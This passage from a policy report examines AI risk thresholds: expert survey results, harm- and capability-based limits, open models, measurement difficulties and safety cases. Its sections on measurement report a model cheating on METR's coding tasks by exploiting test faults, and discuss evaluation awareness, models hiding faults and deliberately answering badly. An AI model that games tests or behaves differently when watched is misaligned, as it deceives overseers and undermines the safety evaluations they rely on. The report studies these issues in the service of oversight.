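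In the expert survey, red lines had slightly less support than capability thresholds (M = 1.01 against 1.13). But respondents were more willing to use them to stop something:

| Proposed use | Capability thresholds (M) | Red lines (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to add safeguards | 1.21 | No such statement |
| Deciding whether to deploy a system | 0.79 | No such statement |
| Deciding whether to roll back or shut down a deployed system | 0.71 | 1.07 |
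| Deciding whether to pause development | 0.50 | 0.93 |

Support for capability thresholds fell as the consequences of crossing them became more drastic, and more than a fifth of the responses on pausing were neutral. This fits the difference in definition, since safeguards don't exempt a model that has crossed a red line.

Respondents were less sure that capability thresholds should be derived from an unacceptable level of risk (M = 0.54). Private-sector respondents were neutral on average (-0.08), while everyone else averaged 0.70. If thresholds aren't derived this way, a company can call an ability dangerous without saying how much harm it would tolerate.

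## The case for thresholds based on harm and on how a system is used

Some consultation participants wanted the final test to depend on what happens outside the model, rather than on properties of the model such as training compute and capabilities. Thirteen discussed risk thresholds in the strict sense, which limit the probability and severity of harm. Fourteen suggested thresholds based on where people use a system or how many people it reaches. The two groups may overlap.

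### Limiting the harm itself

Aviation is the usual model for a risk threshold. Koessler and colleagues cite US guidance from 1988 that the probability of a failure that prevents an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. At exactly that rate, a fleet that flew 30 million hours a year would have one such failure about every 33 years. The limit does not prescribe particular engines or software, so manufacturers can choose how to meet it.

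An AI company could use a risk threshold in the same way. Before releasing a model, it would estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm and compare the result with a preset limit. If the risk exceeded the limit, it would add safeguards and estimate again. Koessler and colleagues call this direct use, and it is the most common way other industries use such limits.

In their view, risk thresholds have advantages besides targeting harm directly. Regulators can measure different dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, which helps companies avoid spending most of their safety budget on the smaller danger. A company that has set its limit beforehand will find it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. Because the limit doesn't prescribe particular safeguards, it won't lock in ones that soon become obsolete.

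The main objection is that nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. One consultation participant wrote that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore think risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing a model but not settle them. For now, they prefer to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds.

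### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

In this indirect use, a regulator or company first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, also called a threat model, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed that limit. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its AI models against it. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use general safety goals to decide which measures to require of power plants.

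Suppose a regulator decides that an AI model must not raise the yearly chance of an attack that kills 1,000 people by more than 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that experts expect five attempts a year.

added risk per year = attempts per year × added chance of success per attempt

1 in 10,000 = 5 × 1 in 50,000

The model must therefore add less than 1 in 50,000 to each attempt's chance of success. No company can test for that directly, so the risk model has to connect it to something testable. Suppose 10% of attackers could complete the laboratory work using only the internet, and 1 in 1,000 of them would also get everything else right. Each percentage point the model adds to the laboratory success rate then adds 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a successful attack. The limit allows two points, so a model that raised the laboratory success rate from 10% to more than 12% would cross the capability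 threshold.

The answer depends heavily on the number of attempts:

| Expected attempts | Highest added success per attempt | Highest added success in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 1 in 5,000 | 20 percentage points |
| 5 a year | 1 in 50,000 | 2 percentage points |
| 50 a year | 1 in 500,000 | 0.2 percentage points |

A tenfold error in the estimated number of attempts moves the threshold tenfold. A model that raised laboratory success from 10% to 30% would be just within the limit in the first row and a hundred times over it in the last. The developer is badly placed to know which row is right. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on how many people might misuse them. The calculation also assumes that the model attracts no new attackers. If it made an attack look easier, the number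 of attempts would rise too.

The same arithmetic can help set safeguards. If filters kept nine in ten attackers from getting any help, the permitted increase in laboratory success would rise from two points to 20.

According to Koessler and colleagues, companies setting capability thresholds in 2024 mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm and paid little attention to how likely that harm was. Thresholds set this way can be too strict, because attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences.

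The invited experts, by contrast, agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (M = 1.22) but gave only moderate support to using them to set capability thresholds (M = 0.56). Schuett and colleagues warn that some respondents may have found the second statement ambiguous. But ambiguity may not explain the whole gap, because a more detailed statement of the same idea scored almost the same (M = 0.54).

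### Two limits and the space between them

Under a single limit, a risk just below it is acceptable and a risk just above it is forbidden. Many industries use two limits instead. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must keep the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), a principle that goes back to a British law of 1974. This means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

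Suppose an AI model adds a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of an attack that kills 1,000 people, and this risk falls between a regulator's two limits. A filter that halved the chance would save an average of 0.005 lives a year. If the regulator valued a life at $10 million, the filter would be worth $50,000 a year. The company would have to install it if it cost $60,000 a year, because that is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit, but could refuse if it cost $50 million. Most real cases would fall between these, which is why critics call the principle vague. Others say it encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation.

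The calculation also treats one chance in 100,000 of 1,000 deaths as no worse than one chance in 100 of a single death. Some regulators reject this and set much stricter limits for large accidents. In the Dutch nuclear industry, the limit on the yearly probability of an accident is 1 in 100,000 for 10 deaths, 1 in 10 million for 100 deaths, and 1 in a billion for 1,000 deaths. Each tenfold increase in deaths makes the limit a hundred times stricter. A regulator worried mainly about AI catastrophes might prefer this approach.

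Respondents to the expert survey supported all three parts of the two-limit scheme: a level above which risk is unacceptable (M = 1.25), a level below which it is broadly acceptable (M = 0.91), and ALARP in between (M = 0.90). Yet they were neutral on a statement calling for two tiers of risk thresholds, one for each level (M = 0.02). They may have thought two were too few, since they also wanted different thresholds for different types of harm, such as deaths and economic damage (M = 1.22), and gave some support to having more than two tiers (M = 0.50). But almost a quarter neither agreed nor disagreed with the two-tier statement, so many may have had no view on the number.

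### Where the number would come from

The survey offered four ways to justify a risk threshold:

| Basis for the threshold | Mean agreement (M) |
|---|---|
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Limits in other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Weighing costs against benefits | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday activities | -0.02 |

The first three are too close together to rank. The fourth, revealed preference, infers which risks people find acceptable from what they do, such as driving. British regulators have used it, but it suits AI poorly because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas the victim of an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

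Copying other industries' thresholds works better for small accidents than for large ones. Many regulators set the limit for an individual's risk of death at about 1 in a million per year. But for accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a review in which the acceptable yearly probability ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. In the same review, the probability becomes unacceptable at 1 in 10,000 under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, and at 1 in a billion under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels. If the regulator in the invented example switched from the British figure to the Swiss one, the permitted increase in laboratory success would fall from two percentage points to 0.00002 percentage points.

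The experts also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (M = 0.82), and they agreed with this slightly more strongly than with basing AI's limits on those of other industries. Those industries' methods may be easier to borrow than their limits. For example, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) adapted risk management principles from other high-risk industries into 65 criteria for judging AI companies' safety frameworks.

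Weighing costs against benefits would fit AI more closely, but it requires putting a value on the benefits. Maritime regulators looked at aviation to work out how much benefit justifies the risk of one death, and they measured benefit by company revenue. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, because a scientific discovery can be worth far more to society than to the company whose model helped make it.

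When data are scarce, governments can fall back on expert opinion to set thresholds. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, argued for this in *AI risk thresholds*, its recommendations for the Paris summit. CFG noted that experts in radiology and food safety had agreed on interim limits before they had precise measurements, and it wanted governments to do the same for AI. But the interim thresholds it proposed combine training compute with abilities such as self-replication, so they are not risk thresholds in the strict sense.

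### What the limit covers

A limit such as 1 in 10,000 means little until someone decides which risks count towards it. US regulators once limited the risk from a rocket launch to 30 in a million each for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new limit permits about the same total risk as the old ones combined, although the figure is more than three times as high.

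Time matters in the same way. Aviation measures risk per flight-hour and the nuclear industry per reactor-year. A period of 12 months would suit AI companies' planning, as Koessler and colleagues suggest, but building a biological weapon can take several years, which would put it outside that period.

The number of companies also matters. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) points out that society bears the combined risk from all AI companies, while most discussion concerns each company's own process. If ten companies each released a model that added a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe, the total could approach 1 in 1,000. It would be lower if the same attackers chose among the ten models. Koessler and colleagues warn that if a company may count its rivals' future models as part of the existing risk, its own model will seem to add very little. Every company could then behave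 recklessly on the assumption that the others will.

There is more disagreement over indirect harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a threshold could be limited to harm that stems directly from developing, releasing or using a system. It would cover an attack planned with a model's help but not income lost by workers replaced by AI. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) take a much wider view in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, including discrimination, economic disruption and lasting damage to social norms, which can build up from many small harms without any single disaster. Their first draft, in November 2024, covered only malicious use, and they widened it partly in response to comments at their workshops.

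The wider the scope, the harder it is to put a number on the harm. Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity is among the easier cases, because existing systems already record many attacks and minor ones are likely to come before major ones. They doubt that anyone can usefully quantify damage to fundamental rights or to the quality of public information. For such harms they would describe a set of bad scenarios in advance. A scenario that came fully true would mark the highest tier of risk, and partial signs of it would mark lower ones. Where even scenarios are impossible, they would fall back on capabilities. (Schuett also co-wrote this memo, so it is not an independent endorsement of risk thresholds.)

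### Where people use a system, and how many

Deployment-based thresholds avoid some of these estimates by relying on facts that are easier to observe. One consultation participant suggested sorting AI systems by intended use so that the rules could fit each field. Others recommended building on existing rules, such as data privacy and healthcare rules. The experts also agreed that some thresholds should depend on other factors, such as users, deployment context or release strategy (M = 0.94).

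The case for sector rules is that the same fault can matter a great deal in one sector and hardly at all in another. Raman and colleagues say, for example, that a model with a very small risk of leaking private data might be unsuitable for health records but acceptable elsewhere. They would also let regulators keep AI out of fields such as healthcare and lending when estimates of the risk are very uncertain, even if nobody has shown that the risk is high. The EU's AI Act already bans some uses and sorts others into risk categories. Some scholars call the boundaries between those categories risk thresholds, but Koessler and colleagues reject the label because the Act does not define the boundaries by probability and severity.

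The number of users matters most for harms that come from ordinary mistakes. Raman and colleagues describe how the US Food and Drug Administration judges a medical device by combining the chance that it malfunctions, the chance that a malfunction hurts the patient, and the number of patients exposed. If a chatbot gives a wrong medical answer once in 10,000 questions, and one wrong answer in 100 injures someone, the expected number of injuries is 0.001 when 1,000 people each ask one question and 50 when 50 million people do. A threshold based on user numbers would work well for this kind of harm, but it would do little against biological weapons, because an attacker needs only one account.

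The AI Act takes some account of a model's reach. When the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, it can consider how many registered users the model has and whether at least 10,000 businesses will have access to it.

A threshold that applies to a single model does not account for interactions between AI agents, an issue one consultation participant raised. Raman and colleagues cite research in which a group of open models working together outperformed single models fine-tuned for the task. Testing each model separately would understate what the group can do. A deployment-based threshold could require a new assessment when someone connects several models or gives them access to outside systems, even if the models themselves have not changed.

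### Open models

How a developer releases a model also affects the risk. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can watch for misuse, block users and withdraw the model. It can do none of these once it has published the weights, and anyone can then fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards.

Raman and colleagues therefore want a wider margin of safety for open models. If the threshold for a closed model is the ability of a human expert, they suggest setting the threshold for an open model about halfway to that level. They also object to judging each new open model only against earlier ones, because small increases could add up to a large danger and nobody can recall a model once it is open.

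The survey's third most divisive statement was that open models should have separate thresholds. Private-sector respondents leaned against it (-0.417), while everyone else leaned in favour (0.515). The survey does not show how many private-sector respondents worked for companies that release or rely on open models.

People could also oppose separate thresholds while accepting that open models are less safe than closed ones. In the invented example, a closed model whose filters stopped nine attackers in ten could raise laboratory success by 20 percentage points before reaching the limit on harm. An open model, whose users could remove the filters, would reach the same limit after raising it by only two, so its capability threshold would be stricter. A regulator with a reliable risk threshold would therefore not need a separate one for open models. If no reliable risk threshold exists, the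 halfway rule is a rough substitute, but Raman and colleagues offer no calculation to justify choosing halfway.

### Rules on use come late

Thresholds based on use can take effect too late. A general-purpose model has no single use while its developer is training it, so a rule for hospitals or banks can't apply until one of them adopts the model. By then, someone may already have stolen or downloaded its weights. People planning an attack would also ignore any rule about approved uses.

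A developer can't foresee everything that people will do with its model. Koessler and colleagues consider the objection that AI resembles electricity, which has so many uses that its suppliers can't be responsible for every consequence. They accept the concern, but think it shows only that regulators must specify which harms developers answer for. The strongest candidates are large-scale harms caused by single events, especially when no company between the developer and the attacker could be held accountable instead. Raman and colleagues likewise want developers, rather than the businesses that use their models, to estimate the risk of such catastrophes.

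This leaves sector rules and user numbers a large role in dealing with harms such as biased lending decisions or bad medical advice, where a bank or hospital chooses to use the system and can be held responsible for the result. Caputo and colleagues would combine the two approaches by assessing each system repeatedly. The first assessment, before training, would use a forecast of the model's capabilities. Later ones, continuing after release, could consider who was using the system and for what.

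## Can capabilities and risk be measured well enough to trigger action?

Regulators can count training compute fairly reliably, but it is only a proxy for the capabilities and harms that worry them. Capability tests and estimates of harm are more direct measures, but competent assessors can get very different results for the same model. Defenders of compute thresholds, such as Heim and Koessler, want to use compute as a first filter because the better measures are hard to take. Critics such as Hooker answer that a reliable measure of the wrong thing is no help. Both have a point, since compute can miss dangerous models and the more direct measures can be too inconsistent to identify them reliably.

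The invited experts had doubts about the thermometers. Schuett and colleagues asked them about several possible obstacles to setting thresholds and checking models against them:

| Obstacle | Mean agreement (M) |
|---|---|
| AI companies may downplay risks to stay below risk thresholds | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Existing model evaluations have limitations | 1.21 |
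| Thresholds are subject to Goodhart's law | 1.20 |
| Many risks have no agreed threat model | 1.06 |

Respondents were about as worried about capability tests as about risk estimates, although in 2024 developers already ran many capability tests but rarely quantified risk. The respondents worried about capability tests were mostly from outside the private sector.

Respondents also wanted thresholds to account for uncertainty, for example through safety margins (M = 1.38). They were less keen on expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (M = 0.62), and almost a third neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. A regulator would probably struggle to add a safety margin to a threshold that has no number.

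Consultation participants had few suggestions for how to measure capabilities or risk. Ten recommended scenario planning, which means working through how harm might arise in different fields, and four recommended adaptive testing and monitoring. Scenario planning can help a regulator decide what to measure, but it doesn't replace measurement.

### When a model cheats

A METR test from June 2026 gives some idea of how uncertain a capability measurement can be. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gives an AI model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day. It then calculates the length of task that the model completes half the time, which is called the model's 50% time horizon.

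When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting faults in the test or using methods that the task forbids. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended on how it scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
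| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | None given |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work. If a regulator had required extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two.

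No method of scoring cheating is obviously right. Counting it as failure underestimates a model that could have done the task honestly, and counting it as success credits the model with skills it may not have. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most for a model this capable. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

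Even so, METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. These suggested that the model was not far beyond its competitors. This method is reasonable, but it depends on judgement, which people don't usually imagine when they hear that a model is above or below a threshold. Another expert could look at the same evidence and disagree.

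Goodhart's law partly explains results like this. Developers train models to get high scores, and a model can learn to get the score without doing the task. The law also applies to companies. Once permission to sell a model depends on a test score, the company has a reason to prefer the test, scoring method or wording that gives the most convenient result. METR notes that the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

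Better tasks could settle how capable such a model is. METR would need enough long tasks that the model can't cheat on, so that all three scoring methods gave similar results. Until then, anyone setting a threshold based on time horizons would also have to specify the scoring method.

### When a model recognises a test

METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying, since it could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release can't show whether such a model has fewer faults or has learned to hide them.

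*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured it in 12 models. They showed each model 413 records of models taking tests and 333 of models in ordinary use, including chats and coding sessions, and asked in several ways whether each record came from a test.

Each model's score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect judge would score 1. The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 scoring highest. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

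Li and colleagues found that using the same questions for every model could lower a model's score by up to 0.08, more than the 0.05 gap between the oldest and newest OpenAI models in the study (0.78 and 0.83), so they chose the best questions for each model separately. The results also depended on which model had produced the ordinary records, because all the models tended to rate Claude's conversations as more natural than those of GPT or Gemini models.

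The study measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, but not whether they consider the possibility unprompted or behave differently as a result. Other evidence suggests that some do consider it unprompted. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the share of cases where the model said it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. The true share could have been higher, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports internal signals that distinguish tests from ordinary use in all six open models it examined. It also notes that developers measure evaluation awareness differently, so their published figures are hard to compare.

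A model's ability to recognise tests matters most for thresholds that depend on how the model tends to behave, such as Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would look safer than it is. It matters less for a threshold for biological knowledge, since noticing a test doesn't enable a model to answer a hard question correctly. The model could deliberately answer badly, though, so a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the knowledge than a high score is that it has it.

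Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts a particular result by comparing its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use. If they have access to the inside of the model, they can also strengthen or weaken the signals linked to awareness and see what changes. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. An outside tester who can only send questions to the model can't run this second check.

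### From written tests to the laboratory

Even when a model's test scores accurately reflect its ability, a high score on a written test might not mean the model would be much use to an attacker. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this question in biology, which ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

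The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together model the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received a goal for each task but no instructions. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. More of the people with AI succeeded in growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of the others), and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining the results of all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62 times.

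The range is wide partly because very few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The experts and experienced forecasters they surveyed predicted 12% and 27%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

This is a problem for any threshold that requires a precise answer. In the invented example of a harm limit, a regulator could accept a rise of two percentage points in laboratory success, from 10% to 12%. The trial's result for the three core tasks is consistent with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about 11. By the usual formula, a trial would need about 3,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point rise from 10%, and nobody is likely to run an eight-week laboratory trial that large for every new model.

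The trial also casts doubt on the written tests that developers use instead. Leading models already outperform experts on written questions about laboratory work, yet they made only a modest difference to beginners doing the work. Both groups said YouTube was the most helpful resource. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot a model's mistakes and ask better questions, while beginners often can't. A capability threshold based on written scores could therefore overstate the danger from beginners. It might still be about right for people with some training, whom the trial left out.

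The trial also doesn't show that current models are safe. Its participants used models from mid-2025, and the results came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. However, their participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which would have made the work harder.

The most useful next step would be to repeat the trial on a larger scale, with newer models and more experienced participants, and give the same models the written tests. After a few rounds, researchers could see whether higher written scores predict more success in the laboratory. If they do, developers could use the cheap written test to decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

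### "Cannot rule out"

Evidence like this often leaves a developer unable to say whether a model has crossed a threshold. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. This meant that the evidence wasn't good enough to show that Astra was below the threshold, not that Astra had those capabilities. A cautious developer in this position applies the same safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold.

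If a company's threshold were a tripling of beginners' success on a typical task, for example, the biology trial would give the company good reason to say that models from mid-2025 were below the threshold, because the plausible range ends at 2.62. If the threshold were a doubling, the company could not rule out that the models had crossed it, even though the best estimate is 1.4.

Whether the phrase applies therefore depends on the quality of the test as well as on the model. A smaller trial would have produced a wider range, and the company might not have been able to rule out a tripling either. This gives companies a reason to pay for better tests. If safeguards applied only once someone had proved that a model was dangerous, a company would benefit from tests too weak to prove it.

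The cautious rule may lead companies to spend money protecting harmless models or to keep useful ones from people who need them. The phrase also leaves unclear how likely it is that the model has crossed the threshold. A developer could use it when the chance is 5% or 50%, so an outsider would learn more from the number.

### Putting numbers on risk

A risk threshold requires everything that a capability threshold does, plus an estimate of who would use the capability and how much harm they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, made one of the first systematic attempts at such an estimate. The project was led by SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management. They modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable state agencies. For each one, they multiplied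 four factors:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They first estimated the factors for attackers who use little or no AI. They then estimated how each factor would change with help from AI that could complete increasingly difficult tasks from two cybersecurity tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

Multiplying the factors also multiplies their errors. If each of the four estimates is twice its true value, the result is 16 times the true value, and if each is half, the result is one-sixteenth of it.

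Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one kind of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, which alone required 50 estimates from each expert. For all nine kinds of attack, the researchers also had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for anything implausible.

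For ransomware, where both groups gave estimates, the people expected AI to increase total risk much more than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as much. The two groups gave similar estimates of the chance that each step of an attack would succeed. They disagreed mainly about quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, for which the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower.

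The experts also disagreed with each other, and a few expected extremely large losses. These high estimates raised the average above three quarters of the estimates. Whether AI-assisted ransomware exceeded a risk threshold could therefore depend on whether the regulator used the average or the median. A few answers were hard to explain. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of their figure for attackers without it, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

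The AI of late 2025 increased the risk in seven of the nine models and appeared to reduce it in the other two. Murray and colleagues think the apparent reduction came partly from the simulated experts' belief that current tools would slow skilled attackers down, and partly from how those experts expressed uncertainty. They advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that other experts could see which estimate they disagreed with, which is hard to do when a report only calls a risk "high".

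Panels this small are common. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier exercise on malware, invited 20 experts, seven of whom answered every question.

Anna Katariina Wisakanto, who took part in the consultation, has worked on a method that requires less precision. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025), which is not her submission to the OECD, describes the method. Nuclear engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage a reactor's core and estimate how likely each one is. They can do this because they know the parts of a power station and often how frequently those parts fail. A modern AI model doesn't divide into parts with known failure rates. Its behaviour can also change after an update, and it may fail in a way that nobody anticipated.

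Wisakanto and colleagues ask assessors to put probability and severity into broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, and to write down their evidence and assumptions. This is more honest than giving a precise figure without evidence, but it makes a risk threshold harder to apply. An assessor might conclude that the yearly chance of a disaster lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. If the limit is 1 in 5,000, the assessor can't tell whether the model exceeds it. The regulator would have to set its limits at the edges of the bands or treat any band that contains a limit as too risky.

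*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the SaferAI project's companion paper, thanks Wisakanto and her co-author Richard Mallah among its expert advisers and reviewers, so the two efforts are not fully independent. If both methods eventually give similar answers, the agreement will be slightly weaker confirmation than it would be between unconnected teams.

A record of successful predictions would be the best evidence that such estimates are good enough for a threshold. Researchers could estimate next year's losses from AI-assisted ransomware, then compare the estimate with the actual losses. They could also ask separate teams to assess the same model and check whether their estimates agree within, say, a factor of two. Cybercrime is a good place to start because attacks are frequent, although attackers and victims keep much of the data secret. Waiting to see what happens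 is neither a practical nor an acceptable way to check estimates for a disaster that has never happened.

The surveyed experts agreed that reliable methods are lacking. On average, though, they were neutral (M = 0.00) on the statement that exceeding a risk threshold should not automatically lead to a decision, such as a ban on release, because the estimates are so unreliable.

### Whether risk rises sharply anywhere

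When the survey team presented its first results on 14 November 2024, some members of the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures asked for more thought on a more basic question, whether thresholds are the right tool in a given situation. According to the OECD summary, which doesn't name these members, they said a threshold might make sense where risk rises substantially above some value, as with speed limits, but might not elsewhere.

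Risk doesn't jump at the speed limit, just as it doesn't jump at the alcohol limit for drivers. Speed limits work because police can measure speed easily and accurately. If risk did jump at some point, a rough measurement would be enough, since most cases would be clearly on one side or the other. A threshold is hardest to defend when risk rises gradually and nobody can measure it well, which may be true of some AI risks.

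AI risk may rise steeply as capabilities improve, because many attacks require several steps that must all succeed. If an attacker has a 50% chance at each of five steps, the chance of completing all five is about 3%. It rises to 17% if the chance at each step is 70%, and to 59% if it is 90%. Moderate improvements at each step can therefore turn an attack that almost always fails into one that usually works. The simulated experts in the SaferAI project often described a similar pattern, in which the AI of late 2025 couldn't yet give meaningful help with the sophisticated software exploits needed to attack large infrastructure, but attacks would be much more likely to succeed once AI could. However, these opinions came from an AI model, and the five-step example shows risk rising steeply without a single point at which the danger begins.

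Researchers could look for a natural threshold by running the same trial on several generations of models and plotting the results to see if they bend sharply. If the results rose steadily, a government could still choose a threshold for practical reasons, as it does with speed limits, but it would need a fairly accurate test.

Some experts at the meeting also distinguished the level of risk that society will tolerate from the method for assessing risk. Assessing risk is an empirical matter that all the tests and trials above could improve, but deciding how much to tolerate is a value judgement. Even if a perfect estimate showed that a model adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, people would still have to decide whether that is too much.

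In practice, technical questions and value judgments are hard to separate while measurements are poor. Whether to count GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating as failure is partly a technical question for METR's statisticians, but it also requires weighing the danger of underestimating a powerful model against the drawbacks of restricting a weaker one. Statisticians have no special authority to make that choice for everyone else.

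## What should follow when a threshold is crossed, and who should check

In 2024, nobody had settled what should happen when an AI system crossed a risk threshold, or who should check whether it had. The OECD's fifth question asked what requirements should apply to a system above a threshold, and the expert survey also asked who should verify that it was above it.

Of the 45 consultation participants, 15 proposed continuous monitoring and testing, the most common suggestion. Thirteen wanted to make developers accountable or legally liable, ten wanted detailed safeguards, and five wanted outside evaluation through licensing or certification. The measures that Schuett and colleagues counted do not include a halt, although a regulator that can refuse a licence can keep a model off the market.

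One participant wanted developers to report a crossed threshold to their own board, to the government and to a separate public authority, such as the EU AI Office or the US Federal Trade Commission. The expert survey listed the same three recipients and the same examples. It was already running in the last two weeks of the consultation, so the participant may have seen the questionnaire.

### The experts' answers for each type

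| Threshold crossed | What the company should do | Mean agreement (M) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Carry out more risk assessments | 0.97 |
| | Notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| | Notify the government | 0.65 |
| Capability threshold | Add safeguards | 1.23 |
| | Notify its board | 1.20 |
| | Notify an independent public body | 1.16 |
| | Notify the government | 1.04 |
| | Prepare a safety case | 0.97 |
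| | Pause if it can't provide adequate safeguards | 0.83 |
| Red line | Notify its board | 1.38 |
| | Notify an independent public body | 1.35 |
| | Pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
| | Notify the government | 1.26 |
| Risk threshold | Scrutinise the system further before deployment | 1.49 |
| | Not follow a strict rule, such as an automatic ban on release | 0.00 |
| Any threshold | Make it public | 0.81 |

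The survey did not offer the same responses for every type of threshold, so only some rows are comparable. Support for notifying an independent body was lowest for compute thresholds and highest for red lines. The compute result fits the idea of using compute as a first filter, because a large training run is a reason to examine a model but not evidence that it is dangerous.

Support for pausing was higher for red lines (1.27) than for capability thresholds (0.83), even though the capability statement applied only to companies without adequate safeguards. Similar statements earlier in the questionnaire, on whether red lines and capability thresholds should determine if development pauses, scored about a third of a point lower (0.93 and 0.50). The increase could come from the wording or from sceptics dropping out, since about 138 people answered the earlier question and about 115 the later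 one.

The statement that a system above a risk threshold should receive further scrutiny had the third-highest agreement of all 98 statements. But respondents did not agree on whether a high estimate of risk should settle the decision.

Schuett and colleagues write in their executive summary that experts agreed on reporting but not on what else companies should do. Their averages don't quite support this, since adding safeguards scored well above publicly disclosing that a threshold had been crossed.

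### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out step by step, with evidence, why its system is safe enough. Developers in aviation, medical devices and defence software already have to write safety cases. The burden of proof is on the developer, whereas in an ordinary test a model passes unless somebody finds a problem.

Suppose a model has crossed a capability threshold for biological weapons and its developer wants to release it. The safety case might mainly claim that the release will not make an attack significantly more likely. Three smaller claims could support this: filters block dangerous requests, staff quickly ban users who get around the filters, and thieves can't steal the weights. Each claim needs its own evidence, such as the results of outside testers who tried to defeat the filters. A reviewer can look for the weakest claim. If the conclusion needs all three and each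 independently has a 90% chance of being true, the argument has only a 73% chance of holding.

The main advantage of a safety case is that the company has to state its assumptions where others can challenge them. It does not solve the measurement problems, because an argument based on a poor test is weak. The company also has a strong incentive to make the argument sound convincing.

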